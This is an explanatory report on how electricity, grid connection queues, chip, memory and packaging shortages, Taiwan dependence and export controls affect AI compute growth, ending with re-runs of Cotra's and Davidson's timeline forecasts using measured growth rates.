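The campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how quickly a site can add capacity once it has power. On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, bringing the campus to 824 MW, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. If that estimate is right, the site gained 206 MW in under two months, about as much as a large data centre used a few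 years earlier. The first Colossus doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025.

### What takes so long

Electricity travels from power plants to a new data centre through high-voltage transmission lines and transformers that lower the voltage. Before connecting the data centre, the grid operator studies whether the new load would overload the system. Projects waiting for that study, or for the upgrades needed to connect them, make up the interconnection queue.

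| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| New transmission line | 4–8 years in advanced economies |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Grid connection in Texas | Possibly past 2032 for projects outside the first group |

The figure for transmission lines comes from the IEA, which estimated in 2025 that about 20% of planned data centre projects could face delays because of grid problems. The turbine and transformer wait times come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's 2026 report by a former State Department official who had reviewed the previous one. A developer can order everything at the same time, so the total wait is as long as the longest single wait. A developer who joins the queue for a gas turbine in late 2026 should expect it around the end of 2031.

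Turbine makers have more orders than they can fill quickly. Worldwide orders rose 70% in 2025. Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* reports that GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, had firm orders and reserved production slots for 122 GW of gas turbines in the third quarter of 2026, up from 116 GW. Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year.

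According to *The IEA Weighs in*, data centres did not directly cause this backlog and account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. They are competing with everyone else who wants a power plant. Manufacturers are also mostly expanding existing factories because they worry that new ones could stand empty if demand falls.

In Texas, developers had requested 474 GW of grid connections from the grid operator, ERCOT, by August 2026, about 90% of it for data centres, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The highest demand ever recorded on the ERCOT grid is a little over 90 GW.

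Most of those projects will probably never be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", Kern reports. Developers may request connections in several places and build in only one. Estimates of what will be built differ widely. New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls* reports a projection of only 12 to 15 GW installed by 2030. The Institute for Energy Research's *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers* reports that Bloom Energy projects more than 40 GW of capacity in the state by 2028. Bloom sells on-site power equipment, so it gains when people expect a shortage.

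Speculative requests still slow down real ones because the grid operator has to study them all. ERCOT received 225 large requests in 2025 and had been reviewing them one at a time, but it now plans to study them in groups, according to Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid*. E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* reports that projects in the first group, called Batch Zero, could get most of the power available on the grid until 2032, and that later groups may have to wait years for new transmission lines.

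### Peak demand and flexible demand

Grid operators plan for the busiest hours of the year. On most grids, much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time, so whether a grid can supply a new data centre depends on when the centre needs power as well as how much.

A grid with no room for a new customer at its peak can have plenty at other times. In an invented example, a grid can deliver 90 GW. Its existing customers use all of it on the hottest afternoons, but they use more than 80 GW for only 100 hours a year. The operator can't promise any power to a data centre that must run all the time, but if the local lines can carry the extra load, it could connect 10 GW of data centres that agree to switch off or use their own generators during those 100 hours. Those that switched off would lose about 1% of their computing time (100 of 8,760 hours).

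Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, applies to customers of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Among other things, they must accept disconnection in an emergency, disclose duplicate connection requests and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. ERCOT's new process also allows partial connections, so a developer that wants 500 MW by 2028 might get 100 MW at first and the rest after upgrades to the transmission lines. The IEA recommends that operators give faster connections to data centres that accept interruptions.

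According to the IEA, data centre developers also tend to request a large grid connection and then fill the buildings with servers gradually, so some of the reserved capacity goes unused for a while.

AI data centres are also hard for the grid to supply because thousands of chips start and stop work together, which can make a site's demand swing repeatedly by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth out these swings and supply the site for a while when the grid is short of power. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

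### Ways round the grid

Developers who don't want to wait for a connection can generate their own power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed projects, AI campuses of several gigawatts, plan to build and run their own off-grid supply. In June 2026 the pipeline of on-site gas projects for American data centres was 47 GW, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides.

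Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects. *The IEA Weighs in* puts all proposed on-site capacity at 70 GW, of which 5.6 GW is under construction.

An off-grid site has no other supply when a generator fails, so it needs spares. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW for a 1 GW site. They buy many of these generators from the same backlogged turbine makers, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for data centres in general. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that figure is the generators' full capacity, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.7 gives 9 to 21 GW of demand that they could serve. The IEA projects that the world's data centres will together use about 53 GW more on average over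 the same period, so most of the growth would still depend on the grid.

Nuclear power is a slower option. By April 2025, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed nuclear agreements, and Microsoft's was for electricity from Three Mile Island. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, a new design meant to be built in factories, have risen from 25 to 45 GW. Some of these agreements are conditional, and the reactors will take years to build. A contract with a running plant can supply power sooner, but it adds no electricity to the grid, so other customers have to replace what the buyer takes.

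Companies can also divide their computing between regions. OpenAI's campuses in Abilene and New Mexico should together have about 2.6 GW of IT power in 2028, more than any single site that Epoch AI tracks. Training one model on both would require high-capacity connections between them, like those Epoch AI considered in its 2024 study. However, developers generally haven't moved to remote places with spare power. Of 21 large American AI data centres being built, Kauf reports, all but two lie no more than 65 km from a city with a population of 100,000 or more.

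### Political limits

About a quarter of the planned American AI build-out is in Texas, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre project waiting for an ERCOT connection and stopped further approvals until the audit was complete. ERCOT had planned to tell developers that week which projects qualified for Batch Zero, a group that Energy Central had put at about 100 GW. ERCOT told the utility commission that the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects and take several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*.

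The order exempted sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, and projects that supply their own power, TechSpot reports. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centre projects, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*. Within days, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits.

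In November, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on data centres. The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November and appears to have issued one of its first permits to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at Starbase. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency understood the audit to be complete, but Kern reports that ERCOT had only finished gathering information. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and Abbott's August order bars grid approvals until the audit is complete.

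Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. John Hall, head of the Houston Advanced Research Center, an environmental policy organisation, told Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) that extending the pause is largely within a governor's power. Ending the industry's tax breaks would take legislation, and Republicans still control the Senate. But a majority of senators already back a bill on data centres' cooling, water use, grid connections and tax relief, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved.

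Other states are moving in the same direction. New York halted new approvals in July for up to a year, Utility Dive reports. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favours more building, says the governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia also want pauses. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Local costs help explain the opposition. Rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%, while estimates of the permanent jobs at the campus range from about 100 to Oracle's figure of 1,000.

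A pause in one state probably wouldn't delay the industry much. The capacity of AI data centres worldwide has been doubling about once a year. If American capacity does the same, and a one-year pause in Texas stops a quarter of the national additions, capacity would grow by 75% instead of 100%, leaving the country about ten weeks behind. The actual delay should be shorter, because approved projects can continue and developers can build elsewhere. If many large states paused at once, developers would have fewer places to go, and the delay could approach the full length of the pause.

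### Whether money can shorten the wait

Some analysts see power as the main obstacle to AI growth, while others point out that it is a small part of the cost. Energy will account for only about 20% of capital spending on data centres through 2030, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on data centres, and the IEA expects the total to rise by 75% in 2026. Companies on that scale could pay twice the usual price for electricity equipment if doing so let them use their chips sooner.

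Developers seem to be paying more for turbines. GE Vernova's operating profit rose from 8.1% to 15.4% of sales in a year, partly because of higher prices. But higher prices mostly affect who gets the next turbine. They increase the number of turbines only if manufacturers expand, which takes years and which manufacturers have been reluctant to do. Power can therefore be cheap relative to chips and still delay a project. The richest developers are least affected by the shortage because they can outbid others, which may be why the largest sites have grown so fast while the IEA's projection for all data centres has barely changed.

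China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts Horinger's power at 170 MW, about 18% of Colossus 2's, so it gets roughly 40% as much computing from each watt. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 351 MW, about 18% of the power New Carlisle should have in 2028. One site can't represent a whole country, but on this evidence power isn't the only constraint, and China's larger electricity supply hasn't made up for weaker chips.

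### Delay or ceiling

So far, the shortage of power has only caused delays. The waits last years, but suppliers can shorten them by building more factories and lines, and the political pauses are temporary. The IEA lowered its fastest-growth scenario only for the near term because it expects the physical constraints to ease later. Meanwhile, the largest sites have kept doubling in less than a year.

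The training runs in Cotra's forecast would also need much less power over the next two decades than developers are already arranging. The largest run of 2030, if it took a year on H100s at 40% of full speed, would need about 270 MW, less than a quarter of what New Carlisle needs today. The forecast's power requirement rises to 3 or 4 GW in 2040. Starting from Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028, a single site could reach that level by about 2030, even if the record for power at one site doubled only every 16 months (arithmetic).

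Even if the power shortage shifted the whole forecast five years later, the length of the wait for a gas turbine, its probability for 2100 would fall by only about three percentage points.

An electricity ceiling is more plausible for the largest training runs in the forecast. If 950 TWh is 3% of world electricity demand in 2030, average world demand that year will be about 3.6 TW. A training run at the long-horizon anchor would need 2.6 TW for a year, nearly three-quarters of that, even with all the algorithmic progress Cotra forecast and chips at the central estimate of the CMOS limit. Shorter queues and faster turbine deliveries wouldn't be enough for a run of that size. World electricity supply would have to grow several times over, and voters would have to accept the equivalent of 2,600 one-gigawatt data centres, although some object to even one.

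## The record on chips, packaging and memory

In its 2024 projections, Epoch AI ranked chips just behind electricity among the limits on training runs and suggested that chips might become the tighter limit after 2030. Since 2023, buyers have wanted more AI chips than manufacturers could make. The main shortage was in packaging at first, then in memory, and by 2026 it was spreading to the processors themselves.

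### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on the wafer, and the factory then cuts it into pieces called dies. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the logic dies, which do the computing, but TSMC makes nearly all of them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced processes, with names such as 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm. Processes with smaller numbers are newer and fit more transistors into the same area.

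The logic dies need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists three HBM suppliers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the server. TSMC calls this method CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Contract manufacturers then build the finished packages into servers.

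Making, packaging and installing chips takes months even when no part is missing. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took another three months, but by the end of that year it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

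The table shows how much of each part the four designers used in 2025 and how quickly suppliers can add more.

| Part | Suppliers | Used by the four designers | Speed of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC, about 90% | About 12% | About a year and a half for a new factory at an existing site |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | Shortage expected through 2027 |
| CoWoS packaging | Mostly TSMC | 80% to over 90% | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 |

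AI chips' high shares of memory and packaging don't prove a shortage, since hardly anything else uses either. Better evidence comes from large customers, who have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the lithography machines inside them.

### Why the shortage keeps moving

A package doesn't work if any part is missing, so the scarcest part determines how many chips manufacturers can ship. When suppliers make enough of that part, another becomes the scarcest.

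Packaging ran short first because few products had needed CoWoS before the AI boom. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but analysts estimate it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That is nearly a fivefold increase in two years. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers still used almost all of this capacity. Epoch AI finds that the shortage eased during 2025.

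Memory then became the main problem, partly because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its B300 has 288. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of the cost of a chip's components rose from half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

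Logic chips were easier to get because AI used only a small share of the total supply. If Nvidia needed more advanced wafers, it could outbid the makers of phones and PCs without waiting for a new factory. That became harder when AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026. According to the research firm TrendForce, cited in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*, most phone and PC processors had not yet moved on to 2 nm, so they were competing with AI chips for 3 nm wafers. TSMC was effectively the only supplier. Samsung and Intel were behind, and chip designers couldn't switch quickly because they choose a manufacturer one to three years before production.

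TrendForce disagrees with Epoch AI about packaging and says the CoWoS shortage has continued without a break since 2023. Both accounts could be true if packaging became less scarce than memory but was still scarce. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* also describes logic, packaging and memory as all in tight supply since 2023.

### Supply in late 2026

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that demand had exceeded what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that in October TSMC said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. It also reports that the company had considered whether customers would have enough money and electricity to use the chips, and had sent a team to the United States to check on power and data centre construction.

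TSMC has reasons to tell investors that demand is strong, but it is also spending heavily in that belief. It has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for capital spending in 2026 and plans to spend more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that the company is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, up from four or five previously.

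TSMC's second Arizona factory should start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027. An extra 3 nm factory in Tainan, announced in October 2026, should follow in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, which is quicker than building a factory. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that the 3 nm process rose from 25% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third. It also forecasts that TSMC's 2 nm capacity will double in 2027, which should draw some phone and PC chips away from 3 nm.

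The packaging shortage may ease a little in 2027. TrendForce estimates that TSMC plans to expand its CoWoS capacity by more than 60% that year, and expects this to relieve the worst of the shortage. Other companies are adding capacity too. A Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard cites an unnamed executive who says that Nvidia is providing billions of dollars to expand packaging at SPIL, another Taiwanese company. Powertech, also Taiwanese, plans a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore that could start production in 2028. Intel is preparing an alternative to CoWoS for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

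The number of chips grows more slowly than packaging capacity because the packages are getting bigger. TSMC measures package size against the reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It now makes packages of about 5.5 times that area and plans one of 14 times for 2028, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks. Each of the larger packages would use about 2.5 times as much interposer (14 ÷ 5.5), so a wafer would yield at most 40% as many packages.

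The outlook for memory is the least certain. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027, with all three suppliers effectively sold out. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that one obstacle is a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that chip production requires. He adds that the few companies able to build chip factories are fully booked.

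Smaller parts can also hold up production. TrendForce reports shortages of substrates and of T-glass, a glass cloth that stops substrates from warping. Nvidia saw the shortages coming and reserved nearly every component early. Google and other companies didn't reserve enough, and missing parts limited how many chips they could produce.

Lithography constrains every plan to expand logic and memory production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC said in October that equipment was still in tight supply. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, won't ease this constraint for TSMC soon. The company plans to start using them in 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

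### How short supply can grow fast

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers, the rate was about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect a pause before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

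Supply can grow this fast during a shortage because demand can grow just as fast. Suppose manufacturers make 100, 250 and 625 chips in three successive years, while customers want 200, 500 and 1,250. Output grows 2.5-fold from each year to the next, but half the orders still go unfilled every year.

Part of the growth comes from better chips. Pilz and colleagues found that in the leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

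AI chips have also taken over capacity that once served other products, and this can't continue indefinitely. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year. If AI chips' use of advanced wafers doubled every year from 12% of the total in 2025, it would equal all of 2025's capacity by about 2028. New factories will push that date back, but once AI chips use most of the advanced wafers, their numbers can grow only as fast as manufacturers add factories.

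Manufacturers are wary of building too many factories. Heim says a chip factory has to be about 80% full to stay in business, so TSMC won't build one just because a customer predicts enormous demand. In *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, Maruccia cites a report that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips. He also writes that Wei told investors the most advanced lines could meet only about a third of demand. That ratio may exaggerate the shortage, because customers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need, as developers in Texas did with grid connections.

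This caution is expensive for buyers. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. TSMC's capital budget is about 6% of that, and part of it is for non-AI chips. Buyers therefore gain a lot if sharing a supplier's risk persuades it to expand, which probably explains why Nvidia is financing SPIL's expansion.

### Demand from users

Developers need chips to train models and to run them for users (inference). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's chips could produce. The estimate uses a hypothetical case in which all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

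To answer a request, a chip first reads the user's text and then writes the reply one token at a time. Reading is limited mostly by the chip's computing speed, and writing by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Epoch AI modelled both stages and adjusted the results to fit 111 measured runs. The longer the input, the less the chips can write:

| Input for each 1,000 tokens of reply | Output of all the chips, tokens per second |
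|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world processes about 5 billion tokens per second. The chips could produce that many with short or medium inputs but not with the longest, which are common when a model works on a large body of code. The 5 billion probably includes text that models read as well as text they write, so the number the chips would have to produce is probably lower.

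The difference in growth rates is more worrying for developers. Epoch AI estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and token demand around tenfold, so the ratio of demand to capacity would roughly triple each year. It calls these estimates highly uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and much of the growth could come from small ones. Changes in price also affect how many tokens people use.

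Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 move the supply estimates in both directions. Total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, less than the May estimate assumed, but capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold. The 2.6-fold growth fits the sales data. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the cumulative total will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, then settle toward 2.5-fold. Even at 4.6-fold a year, capacity for running agents would grow only half as fast as demand.

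When demand exceeds supply for long, some users have to go without or pay more. In spring 2026 Anthropic made users' allowances run out faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year. It expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving quickly, while the largest models are used for work that justifies a high price.

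### Chips for training

Serving users takes chips that could be used for training, but it also earns money to buy more. Heim thinks it really competes with research in general, and mentions reports that research and development take about 60% of developers' computing power. Most of that goes to experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the run that produces the released model takes the smaller share. A developer short of chips could therefore protect its largest training run by cutting experiments, although it would then know less about how to make that run succeed.

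The leading developers can also take chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic a million or more and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Between 12 and 16 million were in operation worldwide, so the three companies used 20% to 30% of the total. The estimate depends on how long buyers take to install chips, and on an internal OpenAI memo for part of Anthropic's share. With the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the share is probably still under half. Other companies use the rest for purposes such as recommending posts, generating images and running open models.

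A developer with enough money can get a larger share of existing compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to use all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal greatly increased the compute available to Anthropic without requiring any new chips to be made.

AI companies can't indefinitely grow faster than the world's supply of computing power by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by about the middle of 2029. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth then would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI hardware every year,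 which it thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop then, because chips will keep improving and total computing power will keep growing for years even if spending is flat.

### Dependence on Taiwan

Most of this supply chain depends on Taiwan. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said in October 2026 that every leading AI chip still runs through TSMC's factories (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). TSMC plans 13 more factories in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of its new factories will be in Taiwan. SPIL and Powertech, two of the main alternatives to TSMC for packaging, are also Taiwanese. A chip made in Arizona still needs packaging, so a wafer factory there doesn't by itself make the United States independent of Taiwan.

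A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could cut off most of the world's new AI chips at once. Existing chips would keep running, but if the factories were destroyed, developers would lose far more than a year's growth for each year of interruption. Replacing the factories elsewhere would require ASML machines, which are already scarce, and skills that few people outside Taiwan have. None of the projections of chip supply described so far includes a probability for this risk, and the trend of 2.5-fold growth can't reflect it because no such interruption has happened during the AI boom.

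The effect on the forecast for later in the century depends mainly on how long recovery would take. A ten-year delay would lower Cotra's probability for 2100 by only about six percentage points. A disaster that permanently ended investment in advanced chips would lower it much more, but it would probably also have to destroy much of the world economy.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Data from Epoch AI show how the rules changed what Nvidia sold there. In 2023 its version for China, the H800, had the same computing speed as an H100. After the rules became stricter, Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which has about 15% of that speed. The 139,000 H20s it sold in the first quarter of 2024 had the combined computing speed of only 21,000 H100s.

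Huawei's chips made up for little of the difference. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei supplied 45,000 H100-equivalents in the same quarter, compared with 550,000 H100s and H200s from Nvidia. Huawei may have increased production since, but a later round of controls also cut off the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) its chips need. In December 2024 alone, before those controls effectively closed the Chinese market, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers. They were worth about $1.4 billion, or around 8% of the year's world market, which Micron put at $18 billion.

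The controls moved scarce memory from one country to another without reducing how much the suppliers produced. American designers were increasing their orders, and by the second half of 2025 they used nearly all the world's HBM. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers and slightly helped the American companies that lead in AI. Forecasts such as Cotra's estimate when anyone will train a transformative model, so delaying developers who are behind changes the date very little.

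### What the shortages mean for the forecast

The chip shortages since 2023 look like delays. If TSMC could meet only a third of demand and supply grew 2.5-fold a year, supply would reach today's level of demand in about 14 months.

The leading developers already have more chips than Cotra's forecast requires for 2030. Its largest training run that year would take about 160,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed, a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Its largest run in 2040, at 1e30 FLOP, would take about 80 million. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have more than that by the end of 2027, although no single developer will.

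Shortages could affect the forecast through the price of compute, which Cotra expected to fall by about 24% a year. Epoch AI finds that, over the long run, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, equivalent to a price fall of about 23%. But rental prices rose 30% in early 2026. If that increase lasted a full year, compute would cost about 1.7 times what Cotra's trend implies, which would set the forecast back about two years until prices fell again.

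The medium-horizon anchor is harder to meet. Even with Cotra's full thousandfold gain from algorithms, it needs 3e31 FLOP, or about 2.4 billion H100-equivalents running for a year at 40% of full speed. One developer could carry out the run in about 2045 if it can use a tenth of all working chips, chips last five years, and growth in the total computing power of new chips slows after 2027 to 1.3-fold a year. Annual increases of 7% in wafers and 22% in computation per wafer would provide that growth.

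If output instead stayed at its 2027 level forever, that developer could never train with more than about 5e29 FLOP in a year. The forecast passes that amount before 2040, so such a ceiling would remove much of the probability it gives to later decades, unless algorithms improved more than Cotra allowed. Nothing in the record suggests that manufacturers are near such a ceiling. They are building more factories than ever, and the number of chips can keep growing after transistors stop improving. Manufacturers would stop building if customers stopped buying, so a lasting loss of investment is a more plausible cause of a ceiling than any shortage of wafers, packaging or memory.

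## Timeline models re-run with measured growth and with slowdowns

Shortages of data, power and chips change a forecast's dates by changing how fast compute grows. Several researchers have re-run the timeline models with new growth rates to see how far the dates move. Some used the fast growth measured since 2020, and others assumed growth will slow.

### Assumed and measured growth

In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's measurements with two forecasts, Cotra's and Tom Davidson's from 2023. Davidson's extends Bio Anchors by adding the effect of AI speeding up research on chips and algorithms. The table follows Astral Codex Ten's account of the comparison. Each figure is a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year.

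| Input | Cotra | Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Price-performance | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Length of training runs | – | – | about 1.5 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | about 2.4 | about 2.3 | 10.7 |

(The figure for run length and the two forecasts' totals are arithmetic from the other entries.)

Cotra's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 75 over five years, while the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 140,000. In orders of magnitude, algorithms account for a little over half of the gap between the two rates, and longer training runs account for about a quarter. Developers can't keep making runs longer, and without that contribution the measured rate would be about 7.1-fold a year.

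Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold annual growth. This looks like a slip, because 3.6 is also its figure for measured growth in physical compute. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's model, which fits the table much better.

The largest training runs support the measured rate for physical compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26. That is 25 times as much in 28 months, or fourfold a year. If compute had grown 1.9-fold a year, as Bio Anchors assumed, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 9e25 FLOP.

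Nobody has published training compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, so outsiders can't check whether the trend has continued. If it has, the largest training run of mid-2026 used about 2e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, but counting them is difficult while developers keep their compute figures secret.

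### Davidson's model with new numbers

Davidson's model links effective compute to the share of work that AI could do. In his central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. In the model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises the result as about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all.

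Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, raised the model's growth rates to match Epoch AI's data and lowered the effective compute it requires for full automation. In this model, full automation means that AI could profitably do any task people did in 2020, after at most a year of setup work.

| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | about 2040 |
| Measured growth only | late 2034 |
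| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox averages several scenarios and rounds the result to about 2030. Faster growth alone brings the model only to late 2034, and the rest of the shift comes from lowering the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers.

That change depends on Crox's guess that the best systems of late 2024, at roughly 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's scale, full automation would then take a little over five more orders of magnitude of effective FLOP. Crox admits that the true share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%, which would move the date substantially.

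His scenarios already include a slowdown. In the central one, growth in physical compute falls from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, and algorithmic progress falls from threefold to 2.25-fold. Full automation still arrives by the end of 2028, because most of the slowdown comes too late to affect that date.

In the conservative scenario, growth in compute slows to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s, algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year throughout, and the requirement rises to 1e35 FLOP. Full automation then arrives in about 2035. The aggressive scenario has no slowdown and gives full automation by the end of 2026, which is no longer plausible.

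Physical limits hardly affect Crox's central date. He thinks energy could hold back training runs above about 1e29 FLOP, and chips and data could hold back runs above about 1e30 FLOP, but he expects developers to reach these sizes mostly after 2030. The limits would matter more if he has underestimated the compute required.

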